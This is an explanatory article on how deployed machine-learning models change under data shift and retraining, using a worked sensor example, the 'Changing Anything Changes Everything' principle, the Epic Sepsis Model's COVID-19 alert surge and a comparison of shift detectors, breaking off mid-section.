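# Data shift and sensitivity to training settings: why deployed machine-learning models change unpredictably

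## How a deployed model depends on its data, its settings and other systems

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The rule takes the form of a model, a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Organisations use models to filter email, rank videos, warn of illness in hospital patients and write text. Since the weights come from data, a model's behaviour can change without anyone editing its code. The incoming data may come to differ from the training examples, retraining may produce different weights, or another system that supplies an input may start computing it differently. Such changes can start in many parts of the surrounding system. Model code is often 5% or less of a working system's code, according to Google's engineering course *Production ML systems*, and much of the rest collects, checks and transforms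 data.

### From training to deployment

A spam filter is trained on example emails. Each example pairs an email's features, the input values that the model uses to make a prediction (such as the message's length or the sender's time zone), with a label, the correct answer (spam or not spam). Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average error on these examples. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. The broader term "learning settings" covers the hyperparameters as well as the selection of data, the length of training and the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices.

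A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold back part of the data and measure the model's error on it. This held-out test predicts performance in use only while the data in use resemble the test data. Even then, one training procedure can produce several models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification.

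Deployment means running the model on live inputs. Careful teams do this in stages, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual ones: a shadow deployment logs the new model's outputs on live traffic without showing them to anybody, and a canary release then sends it a small fraction of real requests. Teams later retrain the model, which means fitting it again, usually on newer data, and replacing the old version. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, reviewed published case studies from many industries and found that practitioners had difficulty at every stage from collecting data to updating the finished model.

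Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through further rounds of training after the initial one. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of the model's answers a number called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely. Gains in capability come increasingly from these later rounds, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of an international scientific assessment. The weighting of rewards is therefore now among the most important learning settings.

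### An estimate from two sensors

The dependencies are easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that an operator wants to know a quantity z that nobody can measure during normal running, perhaps the temperature deep inside a furnace. Express it as a deviation from its usual value, scaled so that its variance (the average squared deviation) is 1. Two sensors on the outside give the readings

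x₁ = z + e₁ and x₂ = z + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are random noise, independent of each other and of z, each with variance 1. The model is a weighted sum of the readings, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training uses records from a test period in which engineers did measure z, and picks the weights with the smallest average squared error. If the noise variances are s₁ and s₂, that error is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + s₁w₁² + s₂w₂².

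The first term is there because an estimate whose weights add up to less than 1 understates z. The other two are the noise that the weights let through. With s₁ = s₂ = 1 the best compromise is a weight of 1/3 on each sensor, and the squared error is 0.333. (Always guessing the usual temperature gives an error of 1.)

Now sensor 1 ages, and its noise variance rises from 1 to 4. The model stays the same, but its error rises to 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.667, twice its error on the held-out test.

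### Three kinds of distribution shift

The furnace model underwent a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The joint distribution of the features x and the label y can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the features. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same product fixed. The spam filter can illustrate all of them, as it does in Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* (2024).

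In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Customers start to receive much longer emails from other time zones, but an email with given features is as likely to be spam as before. The old rule may still hold in principle, but the training set contained few of the kind of cases that now dominate. A standard correction is to retrain with each example weighted by how much more common its features are in live data than in the training set. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that this fails for inputs that occur in use but had no chance of occurring in training, because the required weight is infinite.

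Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. Raschka's filter trains on a set that is half spam, while only 10% of real mail is. Spam looks the same in both, but the filter overestimates the probability of spam in real mail. If its probabilities were accurate on the balanced set, a message it scores as 90% likely to be spam would be spam only half the time in a real inbox. Anyone who knows the new proportions can correct this by weighting each spam example in the training set by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each legitimate one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

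Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x). For example, spammers may start writing messages with features that used to mark harmless mail. Reweighting old examples cannot fix this because their labels are now wrong, so the filter's owners need fresh labels. They may not even notice the problem. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" label becomes "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so someone who looks only at the inputs cannot detect the change.

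A real shift may fit more than one of these definitions, or none exactly. The usual definition of covariate shift allows P(y) to change, so the same event can count as both covariate shift and label shift, an overlap that *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) examines in detail. The ageing sensor fits none of the definitions exactly. The furnace is as hot as before, so P(z) is constant, but the readings are more spread out, which changes P(x), and a given pair of readings now implies a different temperature, which changes P(z|x). Raschka calls this combination domain shift.

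*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changes in P(y|x) are common in tabular data because tables leave out variables that matter, whereas in image recognition changes in P(x) are more common. The furnace model, for example, lacks a feature for the condition of sensor 1. With that feature, and with training records from old and new sensors, one rule could cover both periods, and the ageing would be only a covariate shift.

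### Changing anything changes everything

The operator can instead retrain the furnace model on records from after the change. The best weight for each sensor has a simple form:

wᵢ = (1/sᵢ) / (1 + 1/s₁ + 1/s₂).

With s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1, the weights are 0.111 and 0.444, and the error falls from 0.667 to 0.444. The weight on sensor 1 drops, as expected, but the weight on sensor 2 rises by a third even though sensor 2 has not changed. This happens because both weights share a denominator that contains the noise of every sensor. Adding or removing an input has the same kind of effect. In the original set-up, adding a third sensor of equal quality would change all the weights to 1/4, and losing sensor 2 would raise the weight on sensor 1 to 1/2.

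If the distribution of one input to a machine-learning system changes, the model may change how it weights or uses all the others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and engineers still use the name. They used it to explain why such a system cannot be improved piece by piece. Their larger argument was that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, because developers take shortcuts that save work now but create more work later, which programmers call "technical debt".

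They extended the principle from inputs to hyperparameters, learning settings, sampling methods, the selection of data and "essentially every other possible tweak". The furnace model can illustrate this. A common hyperparameter is a penalty on large weights, which developers add to keep a model from fitting noise. If the penalty equals the sum of the squared weights, both weights fall from 1/3 to 1/4. The squared error rises only slightly, from 0.333 to 0.375. But if all the quantities are normally distributed, the share of cases in which the estimate exceeds 1 falls from 11.0% to 5.1%, so anyone who acts on high estimates would notice a bigger change than the error figure suggests.

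CACE is better read as a rule of thumb than as a strict mathematical claim. It applies to models whose inputs overlap in what they measure, which in practice means nearly all models. Sculley and colleagues went further and held that no inputs are ever really independent, drawing on experience with Google's systems and reporting no experiment. A linear model with uncorrelated inputs is an exception, because the best weight for each input depends on that input alone, and changing one input leaves the other weights unchanged. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), a study of teams at Microsoft, similarly describes models as "entangled" and harder to handle as separate modules than ordinary software components.

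Part of the difficulty is that a learned component has no specification. Engineers can divide a large conventional system into parts because each part has a description of what it must do, and a replacement that meets the description will fit. A spam filter has only its examples in place of such a description. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) traces many of the problems of machine-learning software to this lack of specifications. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) observes that the parts of a large language model are even harder to separate, because training optimises the internal representations, the intermediate steps and the choice of output together against a single measure of error.

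*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of removing inputs from ranking models at Meta that use thousands of features. Engineers would like to retire many of these features because they cost money to store and compute, but removal usually has to wait for a scheduled retraining, and a cycle takes three to six months. The paper's alternative is to withdraw a feature from a growing share of requests, typically 1–2% more each day. The model trains continually on logs that reflect these withdrawals, so it adapts as the feature is removed. Gradual removal prevented 50–55% of the loss in online performance that abrupt removal caused. Roughly half of the loss therefore came from the suddenness of the change, and the rest presumably includes the effect of losing whatever information the features carried.

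### Inputs that come from other systems

An upstream system supplies a model's inputs, and a downstream system uses its outputs. Sculley and colleagues call a data dependency unstable when the input's behaviour can change over time. Often the input is the output of another model that is retrained, or it belongs to a different team that may update it at any time. Programmers have tools that trace dependencies between pieces of code. Such tools were far less common for data when Sculley and colleagues wrote, so long chains of dependency could grow unnoticed.

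They also warned that improving an input can do harm. Suppose both furnace sensors have a noise variance of 1, but sensor 1 has always reported at half scale, showing 0.5 when it should show 1. Training compensates by giving the halved reading a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/3, so the estimates are identical to the original model's and the error is still 0.333. Then a technician corrects the scale. The weight of 2/3 now multiplies a reading twice as large. Because the two weights add up to 1, the estimate no longer understates z, but it lets through much more noise, and the error rises by two-thirds to 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.556. The estimate now passes 1 in 21.1% of cases, up from 11.0%, even though every individual part of the system is correct. Retraining would bring the weight back to 1/3 and the error back to 0.333, provided someone tells the model's owners that it is needed.

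Their remedy is a versioned copy. The sensor team keeps publishing the half-scale reading as version 1 and offers the corrected one as version 2, and the model stays on version 1 until its owners have retrained and tested it on version 2. Google's *Production ML systems* still gives much the same advice, which is to keep your own copy of upstream data and move to the next version only when you are certain that it is safe. Sculley and colleagues acknowledged that somebody has to maintain several versions of the same signal, and that a frozen copy goes stale. Their example is a table that assigns words to topics, which slowly becomes outdated as language use changes. Versioning also protects only against changes in how a system computes or reports a signal. It would not have helped with the ageing sensor, because the noise was in the instrument itself.

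Some dependencies bring risk and almost no benefit. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that moves from old product numbers to new ones and leaves both in its model as features. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, a programmer deletes the code that fills them in, and the model's predictions for those products get worse. To find such unneeded features, they recommend regularly retraining the model without each feature in turn and checking whether anything gets worse.

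The upstream supplier may also be another company. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and edits software) and surveyed 80 others. Participants reported that updates by the model's provider changed how their product behaved even though their own code, prompts and tools stayed the same. The researchers call this "change nothing, change everything". The accounts come mostly from practitioners at large technology companies and don't show how often this happens. Much as in the sensor repair, rules that teams had written to make up for an older model's weaknesses held back the stronger model that the provider replaced it with.

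### Systems that use the output

Suppose the furnace also has a downstream alarm that fires when the estimate exceeds 1. The table shows how the alarm performs as sensor 1 ages and after the retraining, again assuming normally distributed values. A true event is a moment when z itself exceeds 1.

| | Weights on sensors 1 and 2 | Squared error | Alarm fires | Alarms that are right | True events caught |
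|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 11.0% | 72% | 50% |
| Sensor 1 ages | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 15.9% | 50% | 50% |
| After retraining | 0.111, 0.444 | 0.444 | 9.0% | 68% | 38% |

In the last row, retraining cut the squared error by a third, as intended, but the alarm went from catching half of the dangerous moments to catching 38% of them. When the evidence is noisier, the best estimate stays closer to the average, so fewer readings cross a threshold chosen for a different model. A threshold of about 0.91 would restore the old firing rate of 11.0%. Sculley and colleagues list fixed thresholds like this one as a persistent hazard, and suggest relearning each one from held-out data whenever the model changes.

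The middle row shows how a simple monitoring check can miss a failure. Sculley and colleagues recommend, as a starting point, comparing how often a model predicts something with how often it occurs. In the furnace, z exceeds 1 in 15.9% of cases. The ageing sensor makes the alarm rate match this true rate exactly, even though the share of alarms that are right falls from 72% to 50%. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but the weakness is general. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check by ignoring its inputs and always predicting the average.

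Whoever retrains a model can adjust an alarm that uses its predictions only if they know the alarm exists. Predictions often end up in logs or shared files that any team can read, and Sculley and colleagues call a system that uses them without telling anyone an undeclared consumer. Undeclared consumers make even an improvement to the model risky, because it affects systems that nobody is monitoring for changes. They can also create a feedback loop, in which the model's predictions affect the world in ways that change its own future data. The defence is more organisational than mathematical, and consists of access controls and explicit agreements about who may use the model's predictions.

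In a correction cascade, which is a more deliberate arrangement, a team that has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Suppose that a second group at the furnace wants a reading that is right on average at every temperature. The original estimate averages two-thirds of z, so the group multiplies it by 1.5. After the retraining, the estimate averages only five-ninths of z, so the group's reading shows, on average, only five-sixths of any departure from the usual temperature. It is then too low when the furnace runs hot and too high when it runs cool. The reading is less noisy than it was just before the retraining, but it is no longer right on average at every temperature, which is what the group wanted. When several such corrections are stacked, improving any one component can make the whole system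 worse, and improvement stalls. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a variety found in software that runs on language models, "prompt cascades", in which teams keep adding instructions ("be polite", "do not promise refunds") until nobody can safely edit the text.

At a large company, this coupling affects how quickly engineers can change their models. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube chooses videos. One group of models predicts how a viewer will respond, and downstream models learn directly from those predictions. A new upstream prediction therefore gives every downstream model a new input or a distribution shift. To test the prediction properly, engineers have to retrain the downstream model too, and collecting enough data for that can take weeks. Launching it can take months more, because every experimental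 model running at the time has to be updated to supply the same prediction.

To get around CACE, they attach each new prediction to the existing model as a small extra component and block its training from adjusting any of the shared weights, so the established predictions cannot change. Testing time fell from weeks to days. The method loses some accuracy. On predicting clicks, the isolated component scored 0.772 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.781 for a fully trained component. On a task with sparser data, the two were nearly level. The method also protects only the established predictions, since the new component relies on the shared weights and changes whenever they do.

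Entanglement also complicates restoring an old model when a change goes wrong. Suppose the furnace team retrains on the corrected scale of sensor 1, dislikes the result and restores the previous weights. Those include the weight of 2/3 that suited the half-scale reading, but the sensor now reports at full scale, so the error is 0.556 again. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore treats the model, its feature definitions and its data transformations as a unit to be rolled back together, which requires a record of everything that each deployed version depended on.

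## A hospital sepsis alarm in the first months of the pandemic

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and patients do better when treatment starts early, so many US hospitals use software to screen for it. One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses reported far too many of them. The hospital was still using the same model, but on a patient population that had changed.

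### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic developed version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The features include demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures, as Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, describe. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, like the penalty in the furnace example. It converts s, a sum of the features with fixed weights, into a probability:

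p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The score ranges from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee for such tools, explained this in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Hospitals typically recalculate the score every 15 or 20 minutes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two Houston emergency departments where a warning appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan also chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A score of 6 means a 6% chance of sepsis, so even a perfectly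 calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, would produce many alerts for patients who never develop sepsis.

A lower threshold catches more cases but makes more work, as Epic said in reply to critics in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). The best threshold also depends on how many alerts staff have time to answer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines this with Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals and finds that when staff time is short, a model with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC.

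### The pause and the count of alerts

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Singh co-wrote, called the alerts "spurious" and blamed dataset shift, another name for distribution shift. According to the letter, the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Many patients now had a fever from a virus that did not exist when Epic collected its training data. This is concept shift, because the same vital signs now implied a different chance of bacterial sepsis.

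Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 to find out whether alerts had really increased and whether other hospitals had seen the same. They aligned the data to each system's first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

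| Week, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the three-week marks, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert went up at most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied more among smaller ones.

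Part of the rise in that share occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, not 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores.

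### False alarms or sicker patients

A hypothetical example shows how fever could produce such a rise. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alarm catches 40 of them. If it also fires for 5% of the other 950, it produces 47.5 false alarms on average, and about 46% of all alerts are right. If COVID-19 fever then raises the false-alarm rate to 30%, the alarm still catches the same 40 patients but produces 285 false alarms on average, and only about 12% of alerts are right.

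But an increase in real sepsis can produce the same number of alerts. In the last row of the table, the alarm still catches 80% of cases and fires on 5% of everyone else, but 366 patients have sepsis instead of 50.

| | Patients with sepsis | Cases caught | False alarms | All alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patients | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 46% |
| COVID-19 fever | 50 | 40 | 285 | 325 | 12% |
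| Far more sepsis | 366 | 293 | 32 | 325 | 90% |

The 24-hospital study has only a count of alerts, which isn't enough to distinguish the second row from the third. Wong and colleagues state that they did not measure accuracy. They also note that more than a quarter of the people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, which is a reason to take the "sicker patients" explanation seriously. Singh offered both explanations when the study came out, which was more cautious than the letter from a few months earlier.

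Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which version 1 separated septic from non-septic patients about equally well among those with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is only weak evidence that the model was still working, because AUROC, the measure of that separation, depends only on how the model ranks patients. A fixed alert threshold also depends on calibration, which can fail without changing the ranking. If COVID-19 added three points to the score of everyone who has it, for example, the AUROC among those patients would stay the same, but every non-septic patient who would otherwise have scored 3, 4 or 5 would set off an alert.

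A simulation with other sepsis models points to a loss of accuracy. *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) used about 113,000 encounters at four hospitals from 2018 to early 2022. In the pandemic scenario, a model that was never retrained ended with an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.868 for one that was retrained along the way. The researchers worked for a company that develops such models, and their result is not direct evidence about Epic's. They suggest retraining every couple of months or every several thousand patients, which would have been too late for Michigan, where the hospital had to act within four weeks.

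Settling the question would require checking the alerts of spring 2020 against the patients' actual diagnoses, but the definition of sepsis complicates that check. The current international definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A COVID-19 patient with failing lungs who received both would count as septic, whether or not bacteria were involved. The false-alarm explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on the judgement of Michigan's clinicians.

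The pause was reasonable under either explanation. Nurses had more alerts than they could handle. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had designed their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for COVID-19.

### How good the alarm was before COVID-19

In the invented hospital, 46% of alerts are correct at the start. At Michigan, the real figure before the pandemic was only about 12%, calculated from the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The paper covers 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, generated alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. COVID-19 increased the number of alerts when most were already wrong.

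In Colorado, by contrast, Bennett and colleagues had found that 44% of alerts were correct, with an AUROC of 0.73. Their alert threshold was slightly lower, at 5, but a larger difference was that they defined sepsis by billing codes. This definition covered 18% of hospitalisations, compared with 7% counted as sepsis in the Michigan study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. The use of such codes can also change independently of how many patients have sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes new US coding and payment rules after which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately.

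The model's measured performance also depends on the timing of the predictions. Kamran and colleagues scored version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and varied only which predictions they counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Because antibiotics were among the model's features, much of its apparent performance came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

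If doctors ordered more tests and drugs for COVID-19 patients, those orders, as well as fever, may have raised scores. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 2020 alerts showing how much each input contributed.

The evidence on version 1 is mixed. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study at high risk of bias, because it identified cases from billing codes and because a campaign against sepsis tends to detect milder cases. In Houston in 2023, Ostermayer and colleagues found that sepsis followed within six hours of only 7.6% of alerts.

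### Version 2 and local training

Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, replaces the regression with a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a sequence of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the new version also uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which did not exist when the company developed the first version. Health systems can now also train the model on their own patients. When Mass General Brigham did this, Epic set the model's architecture, inputs and hyperparameters. The hospital group matched each input to its own records and trained the weights on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, Dutta and colleagues report.

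*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. All four, including Michigan, had used version 1 for alerts until the switch, so Michigan had turned its alerts back on at some point before November 2024. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

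| | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerted patients who develop sepsis | Sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Still, at least 74% of the patients whom version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth and more patients without sepsis could trigger false alarms.

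The thresholds differ so much that the same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer. The model did worse at the two systems made up only of large referral hospitals, whose patients are more complex and more often develop sepsis after admission. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour of a stay unless a blood count is available, and following this advice excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

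### Per patient and per prediction

The AUROCs in that table count each encounter once. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently, with the scores hidden from staff, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient but only 0.62 when calculated per prediction.

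The per-patient figure uses a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and any other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This makes the model look better because it ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier, and because most other patients had short stays (a median of under five hours, against nearly seven days for patients with sepsis), which left little time for a false alarm. The per-prediction figure uses the highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour of the stay, and compares it with whether sepsis followed within the next eight.

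The second method, which counts predictions, is closer to a nurse's experience. A patient who stays for three days receives 288 scores. If the patient doesn't have sepsis and 20 of those scores cross the threshold, the per-patient method counts one false alarm, but the staff may see many more. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients and about 24 when they counted predictions.

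Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think the likely reason is that an early false alarm mutes a later alert closer to the onset of sepsis.

Results at some other sites were higher than 0.62. Wong and colleagues (2026) report 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, looking 12 hours ahead, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84, looking eight hours ahead. Both tested locally trained versions, whereas Tufts Medicine, the Boston group, used Epic's general one. The evaluation method may also explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and averaged the results. Pooling all hours raises the figure for a model that scores everyone higher early in the stay, when most sepsis occurs.

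### What local training solves, and what it complicates

Local training addresses a real weakness of version 1, which used a single set of weights, trained on data from three health systems, at hundreds of hospitals with different patients and record-keeping habits. Mass General Brigham's AUROC of 0.89 per encounter was slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had measured at its own development sites, although models usually perform worse outside the sites where they were developed. It is uncertain how much of this is due to local training, because version 2 changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the training data together, and none of the four systems in the 2026 validation tested it without tuning. The untuned version at Tufts scored 0.86 per patient, in the middle of the range for tuned versions.

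Local training also doesn't protect a hospital from the next shift, because the trained weights stay as fixed as version 1's until somebody retrains the model. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over nearly six months, but no new disease arrived in that time. If the definition of sepsis changes again, adding new data to the old may make the model worse. In another of Rahmani and colleagues' simulations, models retrained on a mixture of old and new labels mostly did worse than one that wasn't retrained, and retraining helped only after the researchers had relabelled all the old cases.

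Oversight becomes harder because there is no longer one model to check. A study of version 1 in Michigan tested the same weights that a hospital in Texas was using. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and each can have its own weights and threshold, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others. Responsibility is also divided. Epic chooses the inputs and hyperparameters, while the hospital supplies the data, matches the inputs and picks the threshold. A mistake in the matching could make one hospital's model unreliable while every other hospital's results look normal.

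A hospital that tests its own version still has to choose which definition of sepsis to test it against. Dutta and colleagues compared three official definitions on the same 198,494 encounters, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Earlier alerts also affect local data. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine which patients count as septic in the next training set.

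Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital have a committee to oversee its models, run a new model silently before using it, and make it easy for staff to report problems. Software can also monitor the data for statistical changes, but in Michigan the nurses' complaints led to the pause. Many hospitals have less capacity for this work than a large university centre, and Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them locally.

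A regulator can do part of the checking. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a rival sepsis system from Bayesian Health, which the company describes as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The company's preparations included tests in different hospitals and a programme to monitor the system after its release. Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health, who co-wrote the 2021 letter and has a commercial interest in stricter checks, told MedCity News (2026) that any AI tool affecting patient care should face this level of scrutiny, and that clearance is "only the floor". More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of the original alarm in August 2025.

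## Deciding when to retrain: eight business prediction tasks

A model's owners can retrain it on a fixed schedule or wait for a sign that it needs retraining. With a schedule, they spend money retraining models that still work and leave a failing one in place until the next date. A sign helps only if it distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. For the sepsis alarm, the sign was a rush of complaints from nurses. Where nobody looks at each prediction, teams often rely on shift detectors, programs that compare recent data with older data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested three detectors on eight prediction tasks from one supply-chain dataset, using records from before and after COVID-19 arrived.

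Each task is to predict one field of a sales order, such as the payment terms, from other fields. The models are gradient-boosted trees, like version 2 of the sepsis model. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calibrated and first tested them on orders from February to July 2020, and tested them again on later orders. The main results are averages over 50 runs with different random seeds.

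### Sets of answers and coverage

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the right one at a stated rate, here 90%. Suppose a model gives an order's four possible shipping conditions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. The running totals, starting from the most likely, are 0.50, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The order's score is the running total at its correct answer, so the score is 0.80 if the second answer is right.

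To calibrate the method, the developer computes this score for orders with known answers and finds the cut-off that 90% of the scores fall at or below. For a new order, the set contains every answer whose running total is at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.93, the set in the example contains the first three answers.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. The 90% guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. With 99 calibration orders, a new order's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument fails under a distribution shift because it requires the new orders to be exchangeable with the calibration orders, meaning that rearranging the sequence in which they arrive would not change any probabilities.

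### Three shift detectors

The detectors compare a sample of old records with a sample of new ones, and none of them needs labels. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance based on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is close to 1 for similar records and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the old and new records come from the same distribution, records resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and the distance is near zero. To judge whether a distance is large, the software repeatedly pools the old and new records, splits them at random and measures the distance again. On all eight tasks, the probability of a distance this large arising by chance was below 0.002.

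A classifier two-sample test trains a second model to tell old records from new ones and measures its accuracy on records held out from training. An accuracy of 50% means the model cannot tell them apart. In Lee's data, the accuracy exceeded 99.9% on every task. If any feature grows with time, as document numbers usually do, the model can easily reach such a score, which is then weak evidence that the orders themselves have changed.

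The population stability index (PSI), which is standard in credit scoring, divides a feature's values into bins and compares the shares in each:

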